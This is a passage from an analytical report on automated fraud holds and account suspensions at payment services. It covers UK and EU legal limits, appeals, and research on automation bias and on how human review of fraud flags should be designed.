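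The planned payments regulation makes it harder to treat all short holds as trivial. One of its recitals allows a firm to refuse or suspend a payment order solely by automated means only if the firm protects the customer's rights and legitimate interests. This applies to single payments, with no exception for brief delays. A recital cannot change the Article 22 test, and lawmakers can require safeguards for decisions that do not meet it. Still, it would be odd to require this protection if a single blocked payment could never do serious harm.

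A firm is better off treating a hold as significant whenever it stops someone working or cuts them off from most of their money, because nobody knows, when the software places the hold, how long the review will take.

### Making a hold expire

A temporary hold can easily turn into a suspension if nobody gets round to the case. The service can prevent this by building an end date into every hold:

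1. The software places the hold and sets the time at which it will end.
2. A named reviewer may release the money early or renew the hold for a fixed period, with a written reason.
3. If no reviewer acts, the hold ends automatically.
4. After a set number of renewals, a person must decide whether to suspend the account.

Unlike in the veto design, an account is released if no one reviews its case, so a shortage of reviewers costs the service money. That gives managers a financial reason to hire enough staff.

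The best expiry time for a hold depends on how quickly reviewers work. Suppose Ana's service holds all 6,590 accounts flagged in a month, of which 4,990 belong to honest people. Reviewers reach 20% of cases within four hours, 70% within 24 hours and 95% within 72 hours, working at a steady pace between those points. For simplicity, suppose also that they always decide correctly and that each fraud that escapes costs €1,000.

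| Hold expires after | Average wait for an honest customer | Total wait for all honest customers | Frauds released unread | Fraud loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3.6 hours | about 750 days | 1,280 | €1,280,000 |
| 24 hours | 14.6 hours | about 3,040 days | 480 | €480,000 |
| 72 hours | 23 hours | about 4,780 days | 80 | €80,000 |

Extending the hold from four hours to 24 prevents €800,000 of fraud and adds about 2,290 days of waiting. This is worthwhile if a day's wait costs an honest customer less than about €350 on average. For an extension from 24 hours to 72, the threshold falls to about €230. A delayed payment to a supplier will usually cost less than that per day, so a fairly long hold on one payment is reasonable. Suspending an account through which a small business takes all its income could easily cost more.

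Work platforms have a weaker case for long holds. If the typical fraud is a faked delivery that costs the platform €100, the two figures drop to about €35 and €23 a day. Most couriers lose more than that when they miss a day's work, so the platform should keep the hold very short or withhold only the disputed payout.

Letting holds expire has drawbacks. A gang that learns the timetable could trigger thousands of flags, overload the reviewers and wait for the holds to lapse. The service can reduce this risk by reviewing the largest payments first and keeping a low cap on an account for a day after release. Reviewers may also start renewing every hold out of habit, which would return customers to indefinite suspension while each case appears in the log as reviewed. Giving the second renewal to a different reviewer would help, provided that reviewer examines the case.

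A hold's expiry date does not override money laundering law. If the service knows or suspects that money comes from crime, releasing it may be an offence. In the UK, the service can ask the National Crime Agency for a defence against a money laundering charge before releasing the money, and the hold may have to continue in the meantime. A trained employee's recorded suspicion is a much stronger reason to keep the money than a high fraud score that nobody has reviewed.

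### UK time limits for delayed payments

Since 30 October 2024, a UK firm has been able to delay an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. By the end of the first business day after receiving the order, it must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. If a customer orders a payment on a Thursday, the firm has until the end of Friday to establish those grounds and until the end of the following Wednesday, six calendar days after the order, to pay or refuse. A public holiday would lengthen the delay.

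The firm may use this time only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the recipient's bank. Once it establishes that it should make the payment, it must do so without waiting for the fourth day. The FCA expects "reasonable grounds" to have an objective factual basis and notes that an unusual payment is not necessarily a suspicious one. The power covers sterling payments within the UK but excludes card payments that the recipient initiates.

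The power to delay payments was designed for people tricked by criminals. A UK service could delay Ana's payment and call her if it thought she was the victim of a scam, but it could not use the power if it thought she was a mule, because she would be the suspect. Her incoming money would come under different rules. A firm may withhold it if releasing it would breach laws against money laundering or terrorist financing, or if reasons outside the firm's control prevent the responsible employee from finding out whether it would. The FCA gives no maximum number of days for this and only expects the firm to act as quickly as practicable, so a suspected mule can wait much longer than a suspected victim.

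Firms that use the four-day power must cover interest and charges that the delay causes directly, such as a credit card company's late fee. They do not have to cover wider losses. If Ana's supplier gave her materials to another buyer and she lost the job, she could not recover that income under this rule.

### The 90-day notice and its fraud exceptions

In the UK, *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) require firms to give customers at least 90 days' notice before closing an account held under an open-ended contract made on or after 28 April 2026. The minimum for older contracts is still two months. Under the new rule, the firm must also explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them, and tell the customer how to complain.

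The exceptions matter most to someone flagged by a fraud system. The firm need not give notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used, is using or will use the payment service in connection with a serious crime, which by statute includes fraud and money laundering. It also need not give notice if it cannot complete the required identity checks. A customer who gave false information when opening the account does not get the 90 days' notice, but the firm must still send them a notice with reasons without delay.

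A firm that suspects Ana of moving stolen money could therefore close her account immediately, without the explanation that the new rule requires for other customers. But it would need reasonable grounds, and a fraud score of 0.93 that corresponds to a probability of about 2.6% hardly provides them. The rule also covers only termination, so the 90 days do not help a customer whose account is suspended while the contract stays in place.

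### What the EU plans

The EU's new payment rules are close to adoption but will not help customers for some time. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that member states adopted their position on 29 October 2026. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that Parliament's vote was provisionally set for 14 December and that most of the rules would apply from late 2028 at the earliest.

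In the May text, a firm that blocks a payment instrument must tell the customer the specific reasons beforehand if possible, and otherwise immediately afterwards. Within two business days, it must assess whether those reasons still justify the block. Unlike an expiring hold, the block continues if the firm misses this deadline. The article does not require a person to make the assessment, so software could recalculate the same score from the same data and keep the block in place.

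The text is better on contact with customers. Before refusing a suspicious payment, the firm should normally try to contact the payer for information. Instant payments are exempt because ten seconds is too short for this, but the firm should still give its reason for refusing within that time, where the law allows, and explain how the payer can get the decision corrected. A mismatch between the recipient's name and account number cannot be the only ground for refusal.

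Firms will also have to share information about suspected fraudsters, which could spread a false positive from one bank to the next. Finologee notes that a firm may not draw adverse conclusions about a customer from shared data alone. If another bank had wrongly reported Ana, her service would have to look for its own evidence.

### What the customer needs to know

Many firms would tell Ana that they have restricted her account "due to unusual activity", and she could reply only that she has done nothing wrong. A useful notice, which she could answer within minutes, might read: "We have held your payment of €3,500 because you received €4,000 from a new customer an hour earlier. Please send the invoice for either payment. The hold ends at 3 p.m. tomorrow unless an analyst renews it."

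The notice should also say what the customer can still do with the account and how to reach a person. The FCA thinks firms will probably need a phone service or branch staff to support customers whose payments they delay. The planned EU regulation would require free human support, at least during business hours, for people who want to unblock a payment instrument.

A firm should be careful about what it infers when a customer doesn't reply. The customer may have changed their phone number, gone into hospital or mistaken a genuine fraud warning for a scam. In disputes over refunds, the planned EU rules would require firms to ask customers what happened before accusing them of fraud, and a failure to reply would not be enough to prove the accusation. By contrast, Michigan's benefits agency let its software treat an unanswered questionnaire as grounds for a fraud finding.

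### Tipping off and secret detection methods

The law sometimes limits what a firm can say. Banks must report suspected money laundering to the authorities, and rules against "tipping off" forbid them to reveal a report they have made or are considering, or any resulting investigation, because a criminal could then move the money or destroy evidence. Under the planned EU regulation, a bank can still ask a customer about a payment and explain the risk it sees, as long as it does not reveal the report. Asking Ana for an invoice would generally be lawful.

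Giving notice is harder when the customer is the suspect. The FCA says that a UK firm that delays a payment should not notify the payer if its enquiries lead it to suspect that the payer is complicit. This makes sense for real criminals, but it also withholds information from falsely suspected customers, who need it most.

Firms also have a legitimate interest in protecting their detection methods. If a notice revealed that the service flags accounts when more than 85% of a payment leaves within an hour, mules would send 80%. Ana does not need that figure, but she does need to know which payments caused the problem and what evidence would resolve it. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes a similar approach by the Dutch data protection authority. Under the draft, a firm may limit an explanation to protect trade secrets or prevent evasion,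 but it cannot withhold the explanation altogether. A general worry is not enough to justify a limit, and the firm must tell the person that the explanation is limited and why.

UK law has a useful model for cases where notice would do harm. When police withhold notice of an automated decision under section 50C of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, they must promptly have a person reconsider the decision, even though the suspect cannot ask for a review.

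Private firms cannot rely on this rule, but they could copy the trade-off. If tipping-off rules prevent a bank from telling Ana why it has restricted her account, a reviewer should promptly take up her case and look for the innocent explanation she has no chance to give.

### What an appeal can and cannot do

A UK firm that makes a significant automated decision about a person must provide the Article 22C safeguards, including human review on request. The ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), calls for an explanation of the particular decision and the factors behind it. A general privacy notice is not enough. The reviewer should also consider any new evidence the person provides.

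The firm must act on the request without undue delay and within one month. If the case is complex, it can take two more months, but it must explain the delay within the first month. Someone locked out of their bank account could lose their home in that time, so a payment firm should treat the one-month deadline as an outer limit and aim to answer in a day or two.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some people an additional right of appeal. It requires online platforms, except most small ones, to offer a free electronic complaints system for at least six months after certain decisions, including suspending an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform cannot decide them by automated means alone. A business whose advertising account Meta wrongly suspended over supposedly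 fraudulent adverts could probably use this system. Ana could not, because a payment service does not publish its users' content. A driver accused of cancellation fraud would also struggle to use it, because the accusation is about their conduct, not their content.

A right to appeal does not guarantee that anyone looks properly at the case. A columnist in The Irish Times described losing access to Gmail in an automated decision that accused her of sending spam. She appealed several times, but Google refused each time without saying what she had done, and she eventually gave up. When she later contacted the press office for her article, an option most people don't have, she had her account back by the end of the day. Her experience alone doesn't show how Google treats other users, and nobody outside the company knows whether a person read her appeals.

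An appeal, even a fair one, comes after the suspension has done harm. Ana might win hers and still have paid a late fee or lost a customer, and a driver who wins does not get the missed shifts back. Appeals do not help people who never file one. Suppose the service automatically suspends accounts above the stricter threshold, which cuts off 998 honest customers a month. If 30% of them appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, about 240 get their accounts back and about 758 remain suspended. The managers might see only 299 appeals from honest customers out of 2,198 suspensions and conclude that the system works well.

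The people who do not appeal are unlikely to be a random group. Someone who reads official letters easily and has savings to live on can pursue an appeal for weeks, while someone who has just lost access to their wages may have to spend that time finding money for food.

Appeals are still useful alongside prior review. The account holder can supply facts that no reviewer could find in the data, such as the decorating contract behind Ana's €4,000. A successful appeal can also correct the records used to train the next model. The ICO advises firms to monitor how often reviewers change decisions on appeal, because frequent changes may reveal a fault in the system. A low number is harder to interpret, since the decisions may have been right, reviewers may have upheld them too readily, or customers may have given up.

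## How automation bias defeats human review

Few wrongly suspended people appeal, so most of their protection has to come from the review before the suspension. In the invented example, 4,990 of the 6,590 accounts flagged each month belong to honest customers. Of these customers, 499 lose their accounts if reviewers clear 90% of them and about 4,740 do if reviewers clear only 5%, yet the service's log would look much the same in both cases.

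Automation bias is one reason a review team might end up near 5%. Some of the other reasons have little to do with psychology.

### Acting on a wrong output and missing what it left out

Researchers divide automation bias into two types of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output without checking it properly. A reviewer who confirms Ana's flag because the system raised it makes this error. In an omission error, a person misses something because the system did not report it. Staff who stop looking for fraud outside the queue will miss the 400 fraudulent accounts that the model fails to flag each month. Omission errors can also harm innocent customers. If the reference on Ana's €4,000 payment reads "kitchen and hall, deposit" and the system's summary leaves this out, the reviewer may never look for it.

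*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, gives detailed results for an experiment of this design with 80 students. Half had an aid that prompted them to respond to gauges and a map, and the other half relied on the instruments alone. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but the instruments were always right.

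Of the 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was really 94%, but still followed it when the instruments contradicted it. Telling fraud reviewers that the model makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough. The aid also raised the overall number of correct responses from about 84 to 89. A manager who looked only at that total could easily miss the new errors made where the aid was wrong, which in fraud review are cases like Ana's.

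A second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Having a partner made no significant difference to either error. This is a reason to doubt that a rule like Uber's, which required two employees to agree, provides twice the protection, although the partners in the experiment also had arithmetic to do and so were not full-time reviewers.

### Sensitivity and decision criterion

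Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signal from noise, separates two ways a reviewer can go wrong. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell fraudulent accounts from honest ones. The decision criterion is how much evidence of fraud the reviewer requires before confirming a suspension. A reviewer with low sensitivity can't tell Ana from a money mule, while one with a low criterion may suspend her despite thinking she is probably honest.

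Let H be the share of fraudulent flagged accounts that reviewers suspend, and F the share of honest flagged accounts that they suspend. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Then:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

If d′ is zero, reviewers cannot tell the two groups apart. A negative c means that they lean towards suspending. The table compares three possible teams at Ana's service:

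| Team | Fraudulent accounts suspended (of 1,600) | Honest accounts suspended (of 4,990) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1,440 | 499 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Able but severe | 1,600 | about 4,740 | 2.56 | −2.93 |
| Confirms 95% of flags without looking | 1,520 | about 4,740 | 0 | −1.64 |

The severe team is as good at recognising fraud as the careful one, but it suspends accounts on very little evidence. It stops 160 more fraudsters than the careful team and suspends about 4,240 more honest customers. About 24% of the accounts the third team suspends are fraudulent, the same share as among the accounts the model flags, so its review adds nothing to the model. Better evidence would help the third team only if its reviewers began to read it, and would do little for the severe team, which can already tell fraudsters from honest customers.

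If we again assume that a missed fraud costs €1,000 and a wrongful suspension €2,000, the third team's decisions would cost about €9.6 million a month. Leaving every flagged account open without review would cost €1.6 million.

The experiments below mostly report errors and do not calculate d′ or c, so identifying which of the two a mechanism changes requires some inference.

### Anchoring on the score

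People who see a number before making a judgment tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If Ana's reviewer first sees a score of 0.93, the new phone and the quick onward payment will seem to confirm it, even though the model already used both facts to produce the score. The reviewer is then counting the same evidence twice. This mainly lowers the criterion, because the reviewer feels that little more evidence is needed.

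*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how 1,339 Greek teachers responded to a wrong mark. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, when the work deserved either 8 or 2. A list showed which answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grader.

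When the proposed mark was too low, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they thought it came from the AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too high, the label made no significant difference.

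Like the harsh mark, a fraud flag counts against the person being assessed. The researchers' analysis suggests that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, although the teachers gave their opinions of the grader only after the marking. The AI label had a modest effect, and teachers also stayed close to a colleague's mark. Much of the anchoring would therefore have remained if a human analyst had proposed Ana's suspension.

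Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary of the research, emphasises that teachers who were younger, better qualified and more confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious, because some of the differences between groups could be due to chance. A firm shouldn't choose its reviewers on this basis.

### Less search for contrary evidence

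A reviewer who already has a plausible answer may stop looking for others. This mainly lowers sensitivity, since the reviewer decides with less information. A reviewer who stops at Ana's quick onward payment will not ask for the invoice that explains it.

An eye-tracking experiment published in July 2026 measured how doctors search breast scans. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers assessed scans without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The final analysis covered 60 cases. Readers detected 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked without the tool, but 39% when they used it. With the tool, they also looked at these scans slightly less often and for shorter periods. *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same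 experiment, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

However, the eye movements changed very little, from 0.47 fixations a second to 0.44, which hardly seems enough to explain such a large drop in detection. On healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious, readers were right more often with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). With the tool, they were therefore more willing to dismiss suspicions in both groups of scans, so part of the drop in detection may come from readers wanting stronger evidence before calling anyone back.

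A narrower search helps when the AI points to the right place. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. But 76% of the flags at Ana's service point to honest customers.

### Fatigue and long runs of similar cases

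There is less evidence on fatigue. The EDPS warns that reviewers get tired when a firm expects them to catch every fault in a system, but it does not measure the effect. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, cites earlier reviews in which mental overload was the main obstacle to checking an automated output, and in which people trusted the output more when it was harder to verify. A fraud flag is often very hard to verify because the firm may not have the evidence that would clear the customer, such as a paper invoice in the customer's van.

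Fatigue probably lowers reviewers' sensitivity, because tired people notice less. It can also shift their criterion towards whichever decision takes less work. If confirming a suspension takes one click and releasing the account requires a written reason, tired reviewers are likely to suspend more people. If suspending requires the written reason instead, they may let more fraudsters go.

A long run of similar cases also affects the criterion, because a reviewer who has confirmed 199 flags today will expect the next one to be fraud too. Experience seldom corrects this expectation, even though three out of four flags are wrong, because reviewers rarely learn which of their suspensions were mistaken.

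Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), created such an expectation deliberately. They asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they said was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category:

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
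|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. The figures compare the radiologists' performance with right and wrong suggestions, rather than with and without AI, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them. All the radiologists also saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much that run contributed to the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated and that the figures do not translate directly to medical practice.

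### Unequal blame

Reviewers who fear being blamed for releasing a fraudster can judge the evidence perfectly well and still confirm the suspension, because the fear changes only how much evidence of fraud they require.

The formula for choosing a threshold also applies to a reviewer's personal risks. At a precision of 24%, confirming a typical flag is safer for a reviewer who expects more than about three times as much blame for releasing a fraudster as for suspending an honest customer. This differs from automation bias because the reviewer may not believe the system at all. Training reviewers to think more critically won't change this decision, because it protects their jobs.

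The EDPS describes a European Commission study that included experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. This suggests that fraud reviewers will also notice what their employer wants, even if nobody says it openly.

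Making people answer for their decisions may not be enough either. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied airline pilots in simulated flights, holding the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

### When people reject correct outputs

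People also reject correct outputs, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the EU's AI Act names. A fraud reviewer who distrusts every flag would release Ana's account along with those of real money mules.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) summarises evidence that people both rely too much on algorithms and override them mistakenly. In experiments that Green and Chen published in 2019, algorithmic advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but people were usually wrong about when to depart from it and showed racial bias in how they used it. Outside the laboratory, London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk-score recommendations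 to release defendants and detained them instead.

Both the police, who trusted the software, and the judges, who did not, leaned towards the harsher outcome for the person concerned. The Greek teachers did too, as they were slower to correct a harsh mark from an AI than one from a human. Fraud reviewers might likewise accept recommendations to suspend accounts and overrule recommendations to release them. The 2026 mammography experiment is an exception, because its readers dismissed more suspicions when they had the AI. Reviewers' fears about what will happen after each decision may matter more than their general attitude to machines.

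According to Romeo and Conti, people tend to rely on a system too much when it seems very reliable, when they are overloaded or when its output is hard to check. They rely on it too little after seeing it fail, especially the first time, or when they cannot understand how it works. People who are confident in their own judgment generally rely on it less, but they may still accept an output that supports what they already believed.

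The cases at Ana's service are hard to verify and its staff are busy, which encourages them to accept flags. But 76% of the flags are wrong, compared with 30% of the later suggestions in the 2023 mammography experiment. Reviewers might start rejecting flags too readily if they learned the true outcomes, but without that feedback they would have little reason to become sceptical.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Performance fell when the AI was better than the people at the task, but improved when it was not. This is fairly hopeful for fraud review if reviewers have the time and means to find facts the model lacks, but much less so if they see only the score.

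None of these experiments tested fraud or compliance analysts deciding whether to suspend accounts. The Commission's study came closest because it included lending professionals. Goulas and colleagues suggest repeating their design in finance, which would be a useful start. The evidence is enough to treat automation bias as a serious risk in fraud review, but not to estimate whether reviewers at Ana's service clear 5% or 90% of false flags.

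### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS lists twelve assumptions that organisations wrongly make about human oversight. The table applies each one to Ana's service:

| Mistaken assumption | How it could fail at Ana's service |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | Honest customers start using a new type of payment |
| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | Ana's unusual week gets a very high score, so the system treats it as a clear case |
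| Automation does not influence human judgment | The reviewer sees the score before the payments |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | The reviewer confirms all 200 recommendations a day |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Reviewers fear the consequences of releasing an account |
| People and machines work better together | Reviewers repeat the model's mistakes and add a delay |
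| Reviewers have the means to override the system | The screen has no button for releasing an account |
| Explanations improve oversight | A fluent summary makes a weak case look strong |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Managers accept a precision of 24% because a person checks the flags |
| Reviewers know what to do | Nobody has told them what evidence should clear a customer |
| Reviewers are able to do it | They have 1.8 minutes for each case |
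| Reviewers have the right intentions | Their bonuses depend on how many cases they close |

The EDPS supports the list with experiments and case histories. From 2014 to 2019, Poland used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but many had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia, the Robodebt welfare system compared people's reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Many employees processed the notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

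Although case histories like these cannot show how much each factor contributed, they show that review can fail even if reviewers have no particular trust in the machine. A Polish adviser whose manager had banned changes would have had to leave the algorithm's category in place even if the adviser thought the algorithm was useless.

### Whether the argument defeats all human review

Green examined 41 laws, policies and other official documents on human oversight, which restricted solely automated decisions, emphasised human discretion or required "meaningful" human input. He argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people, because the evidence suggests humans are bad at catching an algorithm's mistakes. He also argues that requiring human oversight does harm, because it makes a faulty system seem safe enough to use and shifts the blame to the person who operates it.

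Green cites a case in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, and the technology companies blamed the system's users. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the leaders who chose it bore more responsibility than the officers who relied on it. He argues that if a system needs constant correction, the organisation should improve it or stop using it.

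Managers at a payment service might likewise tolerate thousands of false flags because reviewers are there to catch them. When Ana complains, they could blame the reviewer who clicked "confirm", even though the managers chose the threshold and allowed less than two minutes for her case. The AI Act does not fully solve this problem for the systems it covers. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it makes the system's provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias arises in the workplace of the firm using the system.

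Parts of Green's argument have good replies. Fraud is rare, so even a much better model would produce many false flags. To reach 90% precision while catching 80% of fraud, the hypothetical model could wrongly flag only about one in 5,600 honest customers, compared with one in 200 now. Without the model, the service would lose its warnings about 1,600 fraudulent accounts a month. A more reasonable option is to investigate flagged accounts and suspend them only if the investigation finds enough evidence.

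Evidence that people are bad at second-guessing a prediction is also less relevant to a reviewer who phones Ana and reads her invoice. Green acknowledges an evaluation in which staff corrected many of the errors made by a child welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

Review can also help without being very good. If Ana's reviewers cleared only half of the false flags, 2,495 fewer people would lose their accounts each month than if the software acted alone. That would be a large benefit, though the extra losses could outweigh it if the reviewers also released too many fraudsters.

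Green wants government agencies to test people and algorithms together before using a system, and then keep monitoring them, rather than simply remove the humans. He says it is "an open empirical question" how far better oversight could help. His evidence therefore counts heavily against untested review, but it does not show that all review fails. A firm that wants to rely on reviewers should have to prove that they catch wrongful suspensions. Until it can, it should not lower its threshold or accept a weaker model on the grounds that a person checks the result.

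A single case rarely provides that proof. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that automation bias is hard to prove because the correct decision is often unknown. If a reviewer confirms Ana's flag after two minutes, nobody can tell from the log whether they weighed the evidence or deferred to the score. The firm needs results from many cases where the correct decision is known.

The problem of blame would remain even if the review passed such a test. Green warns that effective oversight can make it harder to hold an organisation's leaders responsible. His main concern is technology he considers unjust even when accurate, such as police facial recognition. Fraud detection is easier to defend, because customers also want protection from theft. But a team that clears 90% of false flags still suspends 499 innocent people a month, and the managers who set the threshold share responsibility for those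 suspensions.

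## Designing the review: evidence, order, authority and time

A payment service can decide what its reviewers see first, what they have to write down, how much evidence a suspension needs and how long they may spend on a case, though it cannot choose how prone they are to automation bias. The design below is a reasonable starting point, but a firm would still have to test it, because most experiments on these choices used tasks unlike fraud review, such as solving word puzzles or judging car prices.

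### One review, step by step

The service has held Ana's €3,500 payment because it followed an unusually large deposit of €4,000. A reviewer now opens the case.

1. The screen shows the facts without the fraud score or a label such as "suspected mule". The reviewer sees both payments and their references, the new phone, the age of the account, a year of earlier payments and anything Ana has said in reply to the notice.
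2. The reviewer records a provisional judgment (suspend, release or find out more) and how sure they are of it.
3. The screen reveals the score of 0.93, the share of accounts with similar scores that turned out to be fraudulent, and the factors that raised the score most.
4. The reviewer writes down the evidence for suspension and the best innocent explanation, then looks for a fact that would help to decide between them.
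5. The reviewer compares the evidence with the service's written standard of proof. If it falls short, the service releases the payment and the account stays open. If it meets the standard, a second reviewer examines the case before any suspension takes effect.

For step 4, the reviewer might write: "Ana received money from a stranger, and most of it left within an hour. But she is a decorator, the payment reference is 'kitchen and hall, deposit', and the payee sells paint. She may be buying materials for the job." An invoice would help decide between the two explanations, so the reviewer asks Ana for one.

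### Facts before the score

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority, gives reasons for this order. One is anchoring, where a reviewer who first reads "potential fraudster" will judge the rest of the file in that light. A score in red can suggest guilt before the reviewer has read anything. Even in an alphabetical list, someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to face further investigation than someone from Zoetermeer.

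Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer is one form of cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three kinds of forcing with ordinary AI explanations in an experiment with 199 people. Forcing made participants less likely to follow wrong advice, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. A fraud team may therefore dislike a design that works, and managers who judge it by staff satisfaction could drop it.

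If every case in the queue comes from the fraud model, reviewers know that the system flagged Ana even when her score is hidden. The Dutch authority suggests adding some randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers can't assume there is a reason for suspicion. At Ana's service, adding one such account for every nine flagged ones would mean about 730 more reviews a month, or roughly 183 hours of work. Staff would also look through the payments of customers whom nobody suspects, so the service should keep the number of random accounts small.

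Having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's output also takes time. The EDPS recommends this order for tasks that are not time-sensitive, and fraud cases are often urgent. The temporary hold solves much of this problem.

Reviewers can also anchor on their own first judgment. A reviewer who has just recorded "release" may defend that answer when the score reveals something important, such as a link to accounts that criminals used last week. This is a good reason to call the first judgment provisional and let reviewers change it without penalty, provided they record why.

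### Recommending a verdict or testing explanations

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested what happens when an AI system helps people examine the evidence but never recommends an answer. They gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme connected some of them. Some of the themes were false, so participants could make the same two errors as a fraud reviewer, accepting something false or rejecting something true. The researchers generated the AI's answers in advance, and 70% of them were right.

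One group had no AI. Three groups received a recommendation alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation, a design that Benk and Miller call hypothesis-driven.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The amount of evidence people required did, as their decision criterion shows. A lower criterion means that they accepted a theme more readily:

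| Design | Difference in criterion from the group without AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and exploration tools | −0.21 |
| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

The careful team at Ana's service, for example, catches 90% of fraudulent flagged accounts and clears 90% of honest ones. If its criterion fell by 0.34 and its ability stayed the same, it would catch about 76 more frauds a month but also suspend about 365 more honest customers. A manager who counted only the frauds caught would see an improvement.

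Word puzzles are very different from fraud review, and nobody knows whether the shift would be as large there. People without AI were also very cautious in this experiment and often rejected true themes, so a lower criterion wasn't necessarily a mistake. The experiment did not detect an effect of the hypothesis-driven design on the criterion, but there could still be one. The group using that design also took longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for people who received only a recommendation.

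Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at telling true themes from false ones, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. That conclusion is somewhat too broad, because their participants were members of the public, not professionals with years of practice.

The most useful result for fraud review may be that the exploration tools did not prevent the shift among people who also had a recommendation. Asking a reviewer for the best innocent explanation may therefore achieve little if the screen already shows "suspend". Ana's service could show the score in step 3 without recommending an action, although reviewers may still treat a score of 0.93 as a recommendation. Benk and Miller did not test showing the AI's answer after a first judgment, so their results support only part of the design.

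### How strong the evidence must be

Once reviewers have written down both explanations, they need a rule for choosing between them. If the service doesn't state one, they will apply their own, which may change with the length of the queue or the latest fraud scandal.

With the losses used earlier, €2,000 for a wrong suspension and €1,000 for a missed fraud, suspension makes sense only when fraud is at least twice as likely as innocence. The service could set this standard: "Suspend an account only if the evidence makes fraud at least twice as likely as an innocent explanation, and at least one piece of that evidence was not an input to the score." The second condition prevents reviewers from counting the new phone and the quick payment twice, once through the score and again as separate evidence.

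Bayes' rule shows how much evidence this takes. The odds of fraud after a new fact equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more common that fact is among fraudulent accounts than among honest ones:

odds after = odds before × (share of fraudulent accounts with the fact ÷ share of honest accounts with the fact)

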